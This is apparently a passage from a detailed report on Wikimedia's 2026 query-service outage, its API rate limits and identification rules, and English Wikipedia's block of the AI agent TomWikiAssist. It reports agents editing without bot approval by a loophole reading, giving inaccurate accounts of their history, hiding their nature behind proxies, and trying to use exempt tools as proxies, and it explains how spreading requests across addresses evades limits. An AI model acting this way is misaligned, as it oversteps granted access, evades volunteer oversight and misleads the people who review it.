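Legoktm, a former member of the Foundation's software team, recalled in a comment on the article that before choosing Blazegraph, the Foundation was about to settle on Titan when another company hired away Titan's makers. When the same thing happened to Blazegraph, the Foundation decided to keep going with it. Bawolff, another commenter, thinks the Foundation should have hired its own people to maintain Blazegraph, since only about two developers seemed to have written most of it.

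On 20 January 2026 the Foundation finished moving data about scholarly articles, roughly a third of Wikidata's items, into a separate query database. Bluerasberry, who works on a research tool that relies on that data and has declared that interest, describes the split as a way to put off a crash by about two years. The outage came less than four months later, but the split was a response to the growing amount of data, and a smaller database can still receive more queries than it can answer.

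The Foundation was planning to replace Blazegraph before the outage and had announced a schedule in September 2025. Its staff tested alternatives from October to March, narrowed the choice to QLever and Virtuoso, and then recommended QLever. On 18 May, a week after the outage ended, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026), a bulletin for technical volunteers, invited comments on the recommendation until 25 May. The migration should be complete by summer 2027.

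Bluerasberry estimates that both finalists have 10 to 100 times Blazegraph's capacity. Bawolff doubted the figure because the volunteers' tests did not seem to cover many people querying at once while editors kept changing the data, the conditions under which Blazegraph failed in May. The Foundation's team later replayed some real traffic on QLever and found clear improvements, but acknowledged that this testing was limited. A faster database would probably have withstood the May scrapers for longer, but it would not identify them, and some clients would send more queries if they got answers sooner.

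QLever also has a small team. Bawolff counted about five reasonably active contributors, many of them apparently students of one professor, and worried that Wikidata might end up with abandoned software again. The Foundation plans to reduce this risk by separating the public service from the underlying database, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the other.

The change will also take work outside the Foundation. Wikidata's queries use some features found only in Blazegraph, and Bluerasberry's team had to modify about 400 queries to move its tool to QLever. Wikidata's own checker for faulty data also needs new queries, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update WikibaseQualityConstraint (WBQC) to use the new query service backend*.

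### What would connect the outage to OpenAI

The engineers' rule of 11 May offers the most direct test of whether OpenAI's agents were involved, because the engineers had to identify the scraper by features of its requests. If the Foundation still has that description and the logs behind it, its staff can compare them with the network addresses and other traces of the agents that edited the wikis. OpenAI can search its own records for the same queries. A match would be strong evidence that its agents prolonged the outage, because timeouts returned to normal once the engineers limited that scraper.

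Even without a match, OpenAI's agents could be among the clients that the engineers limited earlier, but their share of the blame would be harder to work out. The Foundation has not published when the agents sent their "hundreds of thousands" of queries or how demanding they were. At the illustrative rate of 2,000 an hour, a client would send about 189,000 queries over the whole outage, so that many could have done serious damage if they were as demanding as those in the example.

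The agents' known edits elsewhere do not show whether they were active on Wikidata when the outage began. According to a research report summarized by tbreak (2026), they first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. The Wikidata outage had begun four days before the first attempt. But an agent can query a database for weeks without trying to edit anything, so the agents may well have been active on Wikidata before they left any public trace on a wiki.

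## Request limits that depend on identification

The Foundation announced standing limits on its APIs on 2 March 2026, seven months before it attributed any activity to OpenAI. It phased them in during March and April, so they were already in place when engineers limited scrapers by hand in May. Under these limits, a client's allowance depends on how well it identifies itself. According to Tweed's announcement, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), about 33% of API requests came from unidentified clients, and the Foundation wanted to reduce that share so that it could put readers and volunteers ahead of heavy commercial users. Before the new limits, the engineers had spent several months enforcing older rules more strictly.

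### Enforcing the User-Agent policy

The Foundation's User-Agent policy requires a program to send a label with its name, its version and a way to contact its operator. A separate Robot policy, first published in 2009, covers how fast programs may send requests. As of December 2025, *Robot policy* on Wikitech, the documentation site for the Foundation's servers, limited programs without a login to fewer than five Action API requests a second, one at a time. Logged-in programs could send ten a second, three at a time.

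For years the engineers were lenient about labels. One of them wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy* that this had become unsustainable, and set out a schedule for August 2025. From 11 August, a client that sent no label could make only one request a second, and from 18 August it could make none. Programs that sent only the standard label of a programming library, such as python-requests, had until 25 August. Many unrelated programs share such a label, so it is little help in identifying which one is causing trouble.

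The enforcement affected some of Wikimedia's own tools. People could not log in to the Foundation's community blog, and staff could not update a server that tests its software. An Android app for Commons had long sent a proper label, but only from one of its two components for making web requests. An engineer found the fault and drafted a repair for the app's developers. Users of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data, did not see the error message because a software library discarded it. One participant complained that the servers were refusing login requests, and so turning away people who were trying to identify themselves.

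In early January 2026, the engineers tightened enforcement again by setting stricter rate limits for bots whose labels did not comply. From 7 January, people had trouble logging in to the Wiki Education Dashboard, a website for courses in which students edit Wikipedia. The engineers told the Dashboard's developer that its label broke the policy, but the login library had no setting for a label. The developer had to patch the library, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026) records. The servers still refused some requests, so an engineer made an exception for the Dashboard's network addresses. Some requests continued to fail, and the engineers found that many were still arriving with another library's default label.

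The disruption to Pywikibot, the toolkit for writing bots, affected many more people. The label its bots sent had not changed in 12 years. It named the operator's wiki and user page in Wikipedia's shorthand but gave no email or web address, so the servers now treated these bots as unidentified. A maintainer asked the engineers to postpone the restriction until the label could be fixed. An engineer replied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *All github action tests of Pywikibot fails due to 429 status code* (2026) that the servers were limiting only about 5% of requests with this kind of label. The maintainer answered that even 5% could matter to a bot in regular use.

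Another volunteer quoted a passage from the policy that accepted a user page written in that shorthand. The engineer agreed that the label respected the spirit of the policy "if not the letter", and the team changed the filter to accept it. Under the quoted wording, the label met the letter as well. But another participant pointed out that software can easily check for an email or web address but cannot check whether a label respects the spirit of a policy, and wanted the Foundation to clearly require an email or web address.

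The maintainer's own bot still got errors on 10 January, even though it identified itself properly with both a web address and an email address. An engineer said the errors were intentional because the bot was exceeding 100 uncached requests in ten seconds, and suggested that it log in with an account that had the bot flag. The servers were also sending waiting times in a format that made the toolkit fail, such as "11.000" seconds instead of "11". The engineers corrected the format.

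The company Geneea keeps its own copy of Wikidata to run heavy queries without burdening the public service. By late January, the servers were refusing the steady requests that kept this copy up to date, even though Geneea identified itself as required. It had written several times to the Foundation's address for such problems "to no avail", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked* (2026). A company in this position has little reason to keep identifying itself, and if it gives up its copy, its queries may move to the public service.

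### The January block on the query service

The engineers had exempted the Wikidata Query Service from the label rules in 2025. Some researchers run their own databases that send part of a query to Wikidata, and several of the database programs they use could not send a compliant label. The exemption was due to end at the start of 2026, but the team responsible for the service got it extended to 18 February to have time to warn users, according to Wikimedia Phabricator task T402959, *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked by stricter user*.

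One day in January, before the extension ran out, a scraper began flooding the service at about 10:00 UTC. At the peak, most queries returned errors. At around 12:00 the engineers added a rule to block bots, and the service recovered, but they noticed queries had fallen too sharply. They relaxed the rule at about 14:10, then restored the stricter rule when the scraping resumed.

One of the programs this stopped was AcgServiceBot, which sent two requests an hour with a label that linked to its own web page. On 27 January its operator reported that the bot had failed for four hours in a row and had received a message to respect the Robot policy. An engineer replied that the message was wrong and that they had applied the block "hastily as the service was completely down". The engineers then loosened the rule twice more.

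In the operator's tests, after a change to the headers, the bot got through from the operator's own computer but not from GitHub, which hosts code and rents out machines to run it. The rule may therefore have depended on the network address as well as the label, and been stricter for cloud services' addresses.

The engineers removed the exemption in February as planned. One researcher's queries then stopped working. The researcher had added a label to their own script, but the script connected only to their own database, and the database had to identify itself to Wikidata. Updating the database software solved the problem. Newer versions of some of these programs send their own name and version number, which was enough to get a request through in 2025 but doesn't identify who is making the request.

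### The limits of March and April 2026

The Foundation switched on the first of the new API limits on 12 March. They applied to unidentified programs and logged-out browser users, according to Kinzler (2026), a principal engineer at the Foundation. That month MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed the following tiers.

| Client | How the server recognizes it | Requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
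| Unidentified program | Network address only | 500 |
| Program with a compliant User-Agent but no login | Its label | "Low", no figure given |
| Browser without a login | Its requests resemble a browser's | 1,000 |
| Browser with a login | Session cookie | "Medium", no figure given |
| Authenticated bot | Login token or session cookie | 10,000 |
| Approved bot | Account with a bot flag on any wiki | "Very high" |
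| Tool on Wikimedia's own cloud servers | Where it runs, plus its label | "Very high" |
| Known client | Known to the Foundation | "Very high" |

According to the announcement, approved bots were exempt, and tools hosted by Wikimedia were exempt "for now". The limits count requests to all Wikimedia sites together, so a program cannot get a fresh allowance by moving from Wikipedia to Commons. The Foundation's interface for machine-learning models kept separate, much looser limits, starting at 50,000 requests an hour, according to Wikimedia's *Rate limits*.

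The limit of 500 requests an hour for unidentified programs works out to about one every seven seconds. The Robot policy's limit of five a second for programs without a login would have allowed 18,000 an hour. The documentation for another interface, the REST API, once allowed 200 a second, but a developer complained on Wikimedia Phabricator after the servers refused requests well below that rate.

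The Foundation also reversed its earlier advice and now wanted programs to log in. The Robot policy had told them not to send login cookies to the REST API. Tweed explained that this guidance was meant to let the servers answer more requests from saved copies. The Foundation expected the change to add little load and planned to improve the caching of logged-in requests over the following year.

Under the hourly limits, if a reader used up the allowance ten minutes into the hour, page previews and the visual editor stopped working until the next hour began. An engineer explained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *massviews hits 429 Too Many Requests despite making requests synchronously* (2019) that a per-minute limit would reset sooner, but people would hit it constantly if it were low, and a scraper could keep going at that rate all day if it were high.

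The Foundation chose limits per minute anyway. Wikipedia's *Tech news* (2026) reported on 4 May that the second phase, which covered identified clients, was in place and that limits were now set per minute instead of per hour. The only new figure to surface is 200 requests a minute for a browser without a login, which Arias Mallo (2026) quoted from the documentation in late April in *Wikipedia returning 429 for some images*. A client that kept this up could make 12,000 requests an hour, twelve times the March limit. The new limit helps readers who open many pages in a short time, but it also helps any scraper or AI agent that controls a real browser.

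According to the same bulletin, the Foundation had identified around 64% of automated API traffic. This does not show whether the 33% had fallen, because the 33% was a share of all API requests, including those from browsers. It is also unclear how many of the identified programs had given a true name. The Foundation does not appear to have announced any change to the limits since its October findings.

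The second phase was in force three days before the query service failed on 7 May, but the API limits did not keep the scrapers out. They may not have covered the query service, which had its own throttle.

### What counts as identification

A User-Agent label is the easiest form of identification to provide and to fake. The servers can check that the label contains something that looks like an email or web address, but not that the address belongs to the sender. Some libraries pass this check by accident because their default label links to the library's own code. The engineers later added a rule against such labels. According to Wikitech's *Bot traffic*, malicious operators have repeatedly copied the labels of well-known crawlers, hoping to avoid bans.

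For crawlers that make many requests, the Foundation therefore offers to check the label against a list of network addresses. The operator publishes the list as a file on the web domain named in the label, and the Foundation downloads it every day. If a bot calls itself FooBot and gives foobar.com as its site, only someone who controls foobar.com can publish its list. An impostor can copy the label, but its requests will come from addresses that are not on the list.

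A network address is harder to fake than a label because the server sends its response to that address. The check works only if no one else uses the operator's listed addresses, so the Foundation asks for ranges as small as possible and will not accept "all of AWS" (Amazon's cloud service). Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would use cryptographic signatures instead of addresses.

MediaWiki already gives each program that logs in a token containing information about the account and a signature made with a secret key. The program sends the token with each request, so the outer servers can check the signature before the request reaches the wiki. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What layers of the MediaWiki traffic stack involve rate limiting* describes an older version of this system that wrote the account's request limit into the token. The new system ignores limits in old tokens and uses the account's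 current rights, so an operator who loses a bot flag also loses the allowance that came with it.

The signature proves which account a request belongs to, but not who controls the account. Anyone can open an account for free, and at the March rate, 100 accounts could make a million requests in an hour. However, MediaWiki limits how quickly people can create accounts, and administrators can block the ones they notice.

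The Foundation relies more on trust inside its own cloud, where volunteers run tools for free on Toolforge. Requests from there can share a network address, so the servers count them by User-Agent instead. The Wikimedia Phabricator ticket that proposed this explicitly assumes that no malicious client on the cloud will send randomized User-Agents. The Foundation also grants some exceptions based on trust. In February 2026, Lavagetto, a Foundation engineer, let the volunteer translation site translatewiki.net keep fetching data at its old rate because it had never caused a problem (Lavagetto, 2026).

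### One address or two hundred

Suppose an operator wants to make a million API requests without identifying itself. At the March limit of 500 an hour, one network address would need 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. If the operator spread the requests evenly over 200 addresses, the job would take 10 hours.

An operator that follows the rules and logs in with a single bot account would need 100 hours to make the same million requests, ten times as long as the operator with 200 anonymous addresses. The identified operator can ask for a bot flag or an exception, but it has to persuade someone to grant it.

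Spreading requests like this breaks the Wikimedia Foundation's API Usage Guidelines, which forbid operators from circumventing the limits imposed on them. The guidelines define an operator as anyone who deploys software that calls the APIs, so OpenAI would be the operator of agents that it launched itself. But the Foundation can enforce the rule only if it recognizes the 200 addresses as one client.

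Agents that run on a large cloud service can get around a per-address request limit without anyone planning it. If a company runs hundreds of agents, each on its own rented machine with its own public address, each agent gets its own allowance. If the machines share a public address, the agents share one allowance and soon use it up. Whether agents reach the limit then depends more on how the cloud network is set up than on how many requests each agent makes.

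If the Foundation counted all of a cloud provider's addresses as one client, it would restrict unrelated users because of one another's traffic. eSecurity Planet reported that almost all the suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure. GitHub's rented machines also run on Azure, and volunteers use them to test Pywikibot and to run small bots such as AcgServiceBot. The Pywikibot tests and AcgServiceBot both had trouble with Wikimedia's limits in January.

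The limits also restrict the rate of requests rather than the total, so OpenAI's agents could have stayed within them while making the millions of API requests that the Foundation attributes to them. Seven addresses that each made 500 requests an hour, day and night, would pass five million in two months without exceeding the limit. The Foundation has not said when the agents made their requests, from how many addresses, or whether its servers refused any. If the traffic began in May, when OpenAI says its agents' misbehavior started, the limits were already in force and did not prevent it.

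The limits may still have slowed the agents down, and slower traffic is easier for the servers to handle. They are most effective against a program that sends all its requests from one machine, as many careless scrapers do.

### What the limits cost volunteers and researchers

Hours after the announcement on 2 March, the volunteer developer Sohom Datta objected on the developers' mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026). Datta accepted that the Foundation had to reduce bot traffic, but saw no evidence that volunteers' homemade bots were the cause. A volunteer whose bot had previously needed only a proper label might now have to spend a week adding support for OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program prove it acts for an account. The announcement also described the limits only as "low" or "high", so developers could not tell whether they needed to do this work.

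The Foundation replied that it was still settling the figures, that older login methods would work if the program also sent cookies, and that tools on its own cloud needed no login. It agreed that the move to OAuth 2.0 needed better documentation but said it could not wait for that, given the pressure on its servers. The reply addresses the worry that bots would stop working altogether, but the Foundation did not dispute Datta's point that volunteers had to do extra work because of other people's traffic.

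Datta also thought the bot flag was a poor way around the limits. On English Wikipedia, a volunteer might need a month or more of discussion to get one, just to download data for a single analysis, and might decide not to bother. The Foundation said it had mentioned the flag mainly to help existing tools through the change, and that an ordinary login would be enough for most people.

Datta objected most strongly to the suggestion that heavy users turn to Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service, arguing that volunteers should never have to pay for data they had compiled themselves. The Foundation replied that it had meant the suggestion for commercial users and that volunteers could ask for free access.

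Piotr Gackowski had been making more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, many of them to describe what Commons images show. After 12 March, two of the tools he used for this, Depictor and Wikicrowd, effectively stopped working for him. He wrote that every tool he had recommended in a 2024 conference talk was now severely limited in some way. Kinzler replied that the Foundation did not want to break such tools but could not tell them apart from commercial scrapers, so the tools would have to either move to Wikimedia's cloud or require users to log in.

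Massviews, which volunteers use to count visits to large groups of articles, needed a bigger change. A report can cover 20,000 pages, and the tool sent a request for each one from the user's browser. At 1,000 requests an hour, a report that size would have taken 20 hours. The developer got the tool working again by passing the requests through a server on Wikimedia's cloud, but a report on 10,000 pages now took about 20 minutes instead of less than one. The developer planned to switch later to asking users to log in, which the engineers preferred.

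For weeks, OpenRefine's users got errors and incomplete results when matching names in their tables to Wikidata entries. In a 2024 survey, 44% of respondents used this matching service, Magdinier writes in *Wikidata rate limiting and reconciliation service*. Much of the trouble arose because the service sent many people's requests through one private server, which made them look like a single very busy client to Wikimedia. It was also unclear who was responsible for maintaining the service. OpenRefine includes it in its program but does not run it, and had to ask others to fix its User-Agent label. The service's operators eventually redirected the traffic to a copy on Wikimedia's cloud. A contributor to the OpenRefine forum thread *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* explained that this copy should work "even without changes to the User-Agent".

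Some requests that spring were refused for reasons other than the new API limits. Nakavo, a two-person company building a travel app, had a login token and had made only about 150 requests when it began getting errors in April. The cause was a separate rule on images, and the company was apparently downloading full-size originals when standard thumbnails would have been enough, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Nakavo*. Arias Mallo, who works on a small browser called Dillo, found that it could not load seven images on a Wikipedia page that Firefox loaded fully. He suspected the new limit on browsers, but the images came from the media servers, and he had not found the cause. Several rules produce the same error code, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which one a program has broken.

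Massviews and OpenRefine's matching service both escaped the limits by moving to Wikimedia's cloud. But if a tool there fetches data for anyone who asks, it can act as a proxy that is exempt from the limits. In March 2026, an engineer warned the developer of Massviews that the arrangement would work only "until some scraper discovers that proxy". The developer added basic checks that requests came from the tool itself. Months after the warning, the Foundation reported that the agents had tried to use Etherpad as a proxy. An agent that looks for such openings could also use an exempt tool to get more data out of Wikimedia itself.

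## Rules for agents that edit, and the block of TomWikiAssist

The Foundation limits how many requests a program can send, but the volunteers on each wiki decide whether it may edit automatically. English Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, provided that the community approves them and a person supervises them. In March 2026 an administrator used this rule to block TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that was writing articles about AI. Seven months later, the Foundation announced that agents it attributed to OpenAI had also edited its wikis without approval.

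### How a bot gets approval

Someone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia files a request that describes the task and how the program works. According to Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms, anyone may comment on the request, including people without an account. Reviewers consider whether editors want the task done and whether the program is technically sound. Before approving a task, they can run a trial in which the bot makes a limited number of edits for volunteers to check. An approved bot gets the bot flag, which gives it higher request limits.

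Reviewers also judge the operator. They may quickly close a request from a newcomer to Wikipedia, according to the site's advice page *Not ready to be a bot operator*. Applicants can try again once they have more experience, and in the meantime can practice with the kinds of bots that need no approval. Many respected operators had requests refused before later ones succeeded.

Editors can look up details of an approved bot on Wikipedia. For example, the page for a bot run by the volunteer Taavi gives the operator's user name, links to the requests behind the bot's tasks, and records that Taavi has published the source code. It also has a notice requesting that administrators block the bot if it malfunctions or causes harm, so they can stop it before discussing the fault with Taavi.

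Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot loses its flag and approvals if neither it nor its operator has been active for two years, and the operator must file a new request to bring it back. When a bot edits on other people's instructions, the policy recommends making the edits through the account of the person who asked for them. If the bot uses its own account instead, one condition is that editors can see who asked for the edits.

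### Why open-ended agents fit the process badly

If an operator tells an agent to improve any articles it finds interesting, the operator cannot describe the task in an approval request because the agent will choose it later. Reviewers therefore cannot ask other editors whether they want it done. Publishing the source code also helps less than it does with an ordinary bot. A volunteer can read a script that repairs dead links and predict its edits, but an agent's code mostly passes instructions to a language model, so nobody can tell from the code what the model will write.

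A trial is also less informative for an agent. If a bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 6%, because a bot with that rate would make at least one mistake in about 95% of such trials. But the estimate holds only if later edits resemble the trial edits. An agent that wrote about forecasting during its trial may move on to medicine or to biographies of living people. The operator may also switch the agent to a newer model that nobody has tested.

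An administrator can block an agent's account as easily as any other, but someone has to notice the agent first. Ordinary bots tend to make long runs of similar edits, which are easy to recognize, while an agent can vary its edits and work at a human pace.

Most of these difficulties come from the open-ended assignment, not from the use of AI. ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism from English Wikipedia, has used a neural network since 2010. An agent with one narrow job, such as reporting citations to sources that do not exist, could probably go through approval like any other bot, but its operator could not let it choose its own work.

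### How volunteers noticed TomWikiAssist

Bryan Jacobs is chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modeling. His agent ran on Anthropic's language model Claude. He asked it to contribute to Wikipedia articles that it found interesting, according to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site 404 Media. Once the agent had edited several articles, Jacobs let it work on its own and stopped following it in detail.

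*TomWikiAssist*, from The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, gives the fullest description of what happened next. The TomWikiAssist account began editing on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026, and created several new articles. One was about Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the distant future. The Wikipedian described that article as competent enough to pass a casual check but not an expert's. Editors later replaced the article with a redirect to another page.

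The agent also kept a blog under the name Tom. In *Being Flagged*, Tom (2026) wrote that it looked up papers in public databases before citing them and compared its claims with the sources. The editor Mariamnei found citation errors in the agent's article on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, and the agent corrected them the same day. Looking up a paper in a database guards against invented sources, a common fault in AI-written articles, but it cannot show that the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the agent's edits.

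Volunteers who review new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. An editor, SecretSpectre, left a standard first-level warning on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages. The agent's post about the warning is dated 7 March, perhaps because of a time difference. The agent said SecretSpectre had recognized a pattern in the writing and had not checked the citations.

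The agent replied that it was an AI and put a notice on its user page. In the post, it wrote that it should have disclosed this from the start, because reviewers make better decisions when they know what produced an edit.

### The block and its grounds

SecretSpectre told other editors about the account. The administrator Chaotic Enby, whose surname is Lebleu, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The block came between 6 and 12 March. The agent's post of 7 March covers only the warning, but *The Interrogation* (Tom, 2026), dated 12 March, describes the block and what followed.

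English Wikipedia adopted its rule against AI-written article text on 20 March, at least eight days after the block, so the block cannot have been based on that rule. Many news reports discussed the two together. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) gives the correct order.

English Wikipedia already had a guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, that editors should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The agent broke this guideline by creating new articles, but not by changing existing ones. The requirement for bot approval covered both kinds of edit, so it was the simpler ground for a block.

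On 12 March the agent wrote that it had not filed for approval and called the block "fair". A day later, in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed*, the agent (Tom, 2026) wrote that it had known it needed approval before editing autonomously, but had used an ordinary user account on the theory that the rule covered only bot accounts. This reading would make the rule useless, since any operator could avoid approval by not registering a bot account. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) places this admission on the talk page, but it paraphrases the 13 March post.

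In the same post, the agent blamed "motivated reasoning", writing that approval was slow and that it had settled on the interpretation that let it keep editing. This is weak evidence of why it skipped approval, because a language model's explanation of an earlier choice may not describe what caused it. Editors had also told the agent about the rule by then, so the post cannot establish that it knew the rule when it skipped approval.

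### The dispute on the talk page

A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page. A few days after the block, Lebleu asked there what the account had been for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered that Jacobs had set a general direction but it had picked the articles itself. It also wrote that Jacobs had learned of the edits the same way the editors did. This claim is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's statement that he stopped following the agent closely only after it had edited several articles.

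The bot policy requires someone to answer for an automated account, so Lebleu's question was reasonable. The operator does not have to give a legal name. Taavi's bot, for example, identifies its operator only by user name. But another editor, Gurkubondinn, asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which is more than bot approval requires.

English Wikipedia strictly forbids editors from revealing other people's real identities. But according to The Wikipedian, the agent had published its operator's full name without being asked. Editors could not tell at first whether the name was correct or whom to hold responsible for revealing it.

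Editors also tried what they called a kill switch, a string of characters meant to trigger safety features in Claude and stop the agent from responding. Accounts differ on whether it worked. The Wikipedian reported that the agent stopped responding when an editor first used the string, before the block, but that a second attempt several days later failed. Gizmodo reported that it did not work, and the agent wrote that the string did not affect it.

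The editor who made the second attempt then searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. That would explain the different results, and would mean that a person was adjusting the agent during the dispute. A kill switch of this kind is a poor safeguard because an operator can filter out a known string, and a string aimed at Claude is unlikely to stop an agent built on another company's model.

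After the second attempt, the agent posted a complaint on its talk page. It objected to the editor calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and said that using the kill switch was harassment. It also called the requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private individual. Because of the block, it couldn't post on the noticeboard where administrators handle such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one there. An administrator then also removed its access to the talk page.

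English Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment assume that contributors are people, as the agent wrote on its blog. Editors had no procedure for handling a complaint from a program. It was also unclear how much of the dispute was the agent's own doing. Gizmodo reported that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

The agent's blog posts became the best-known part of the case, partly because of headlines such as 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, which goes on to call the posts angry. They are milder than that, since the agent accepted the warning and the block and objected mainly to questions about who was behind it and to the kill switch. Gizmodo presented the line "There was no triggering event" as a complaint about the block, but in the original post it introduces the agent's criticism of its own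 reasoning.

The posts are not a reliable record, though. The agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before the block, but the account was at most about a week and a half old by then. The Wikipedian noted that the agent also left out the complaint it had filed against an editor.

### Jacobs's objections

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". According to ForkLog's fuller summary, the block bothered him less than the kill switch and the attempts to identify him. This fits the agent's post of 13 March, in which it wrote that Jacobs thought Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits, and that it was fine if editors then blocked the agent.

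He told 404 Media that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that he had expected the agent to do a decent job of adding them. But he had worried about mistakes, and he found some of its articles quite strange. He also expected encounters with agents to become normal and wanted editors to find more constructive ways of handling them. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* describes a later interview with Nieman Lab in which he said the community was burying its head in the sand.

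His complaint about the kill switch is stronger than any complaint about the block. By the second attempt to use the switch, the agent could write only on its own talk page. An administrator could stop it from writing there with an ordinary setting, and one soon did. The block was mild because it stopped only unapproved edits, administrators can lift it, and editors could still keep any of the agent's work they found useful.

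### The March 2026 rule on AI-written text

The rule of 20 March prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, and may adopt the suggestions after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own. According to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*, they may also use a model to translate articles into English if they know the source language well enough to check the translation.

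Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, and Quartz both reported a vote of 40 to 2. That is consistent with Adair (2026), who wrote in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part. Adair and a Foundation spokesperson described the rule as a guideline, which English Wikipedia treats as somewhat less binding than a policy, though many news reports call it a policy.

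Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the guideline. Lebleu told Adair that it addressed growing problems with people and AI agents, and that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Editors had been debating such a rule for months. As early as October 2025, The Signpost's *News and notes* (2025) reported that the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models kept doubling. The dispute with Jacobs's agent, which ForkLog presents as the cause of the guideline, may have won it some votes.

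The guideline covers article text, including text that a person pastes in from a chatbot, while the bot policy covers automated editing, including edits that add no new text. An agent that only repaired links would comply with the guideline but would still need approval as a bot. Reviewers would almost certainly reject an operator's request to add AI-written text, because they look for agreement among editors, and editors had just voted heavily against such text.

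Reviewers are not supposed to enforce the guideline based on writing style alone, since some people write like a language model. Quartz reports that they should look instead at a contributor's record and at whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules. This protects innocent editors, but it also means that volunteers need other evidence to act against an agent that hides that it is an AI.

Adair found that some editors welcomed the rule for its clarity, while David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, thought it was not strict enough. In June 2026 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales expressed a view similar to the guideline's, telling the news agency AFP that newer models invented fewer facts but that the problem was still "very, very bad", according to Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*.

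### The debate about agents that hide

In mid-February 2026, before TomWikiAssist appeared, an editor opened a thread on the village pump, English Wikipedia's general discussion forum, to ask what protection the site had against agents. By the time The Wikipedian covered the thread, more than 36 people had made over 140 comments. Some argued that an existing rule against "bot-like editing" already applied to agents. Others replied that the rule was written to address high speed and high volume, and that an agent could avoid both.

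Several participants doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One editor answered that it made "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" if a person was only pretending to be one. This is right for a block, because administrators act on what the account does. Whether the account was really an agent matters more for estimating how common agents are, since a hoax would not show that agents can keep up this kind of editing unaided.

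On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, to the administrators' noticeboard. It was making AI-generated edits to various articles through residential proxies and ignoring warnings. It stopped when editors confronted it, and an administrator blocked it. Lebleu told 404 Media that editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist because it operated openly. Other agents, Lebleu said, have a reason to hide what they are, since they can expect to be blocked if they disclose it.

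Another editor told 404 Media that volunteers had proposed rules and guidelines for agents and language models, but that the community had rejected or considerably weakened them. Volunteers therefore still handled agents mainly through the bot policy and the general rules on AI text. By June they had also decided that persistent use of AI was a reason to ban an editor, according to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*.

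### Volunteer measures after 5 October 2026

Volunteers are not widely known to have adopted a new rule, blocked an account or reverted an edit in response to the October findings. They may have done so without much notice, because hundreds of wikis make such decisions separately and journalists seldom cover a routine block. The Foundation's list of edits would let administrators look up the accounts involved, and each wiki's block log would show whether they had blocked them.

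On 8 October, a check for pasted AI text became active by default on every language edition of Wikipedia except English. It warns people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. English Wikipedia had received the check on 24 September, before the Foundation published its findings, so the October change looks like the next step of a planned rollout.

| Date | Adopted measure | Where |
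|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Faster deletion of articles that AI evidently wrote | English Wikipedia |
| 24 November 2025 | Guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch | English Wikipedia |
| 5 December 2025 | Automatic filter for possible AI-generated text | English Wikipedia |
| 20 March 2026 | Guideline against generating or rewriting article text with language models | English Wikipedia |
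| By June 2026 | Persistent AI use as a reason for a ban | English Wikipedia |
| 16 September 2026 | Automatic filter for citations that may come from AI | English Wikipedia |
| 24 September 2026 | Warning when someone pastes chatbot text | English Wikipedia |
| 8 October 2026 | The same warning | All other Wikipedias |

Most of these measures target people who use chatbots. The paste warning is part of Wikipedia's visual editor, so an agent that edits through an API would never see it. The filters check the edits themselves and could catch an agent's work, but they look for signs of AI-generated text or citations. They would probably miss a change to a tool's configuration, the most serious kind of edit the Foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents.

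On 22 October, IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) featured Lebleu discussing the ban, unreliable citations and AI text that still gets onto the site. The article says English Wikipedia "has introduced a formal ban", which could make the rule sound like a response to the October findings, but the ban was the guideline from March.

Each language edition sets its own bot policy, so an agent that is unwelcome on English Wikipedia could find looser rules on another edition. Vietnamese Wikipedia, for example, allows bots to create articles. The Foundation told Gizmodo in March that volunteers were still discussing AI across the language editions.

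### Should Wikipedia admit agents that disclose themselves?

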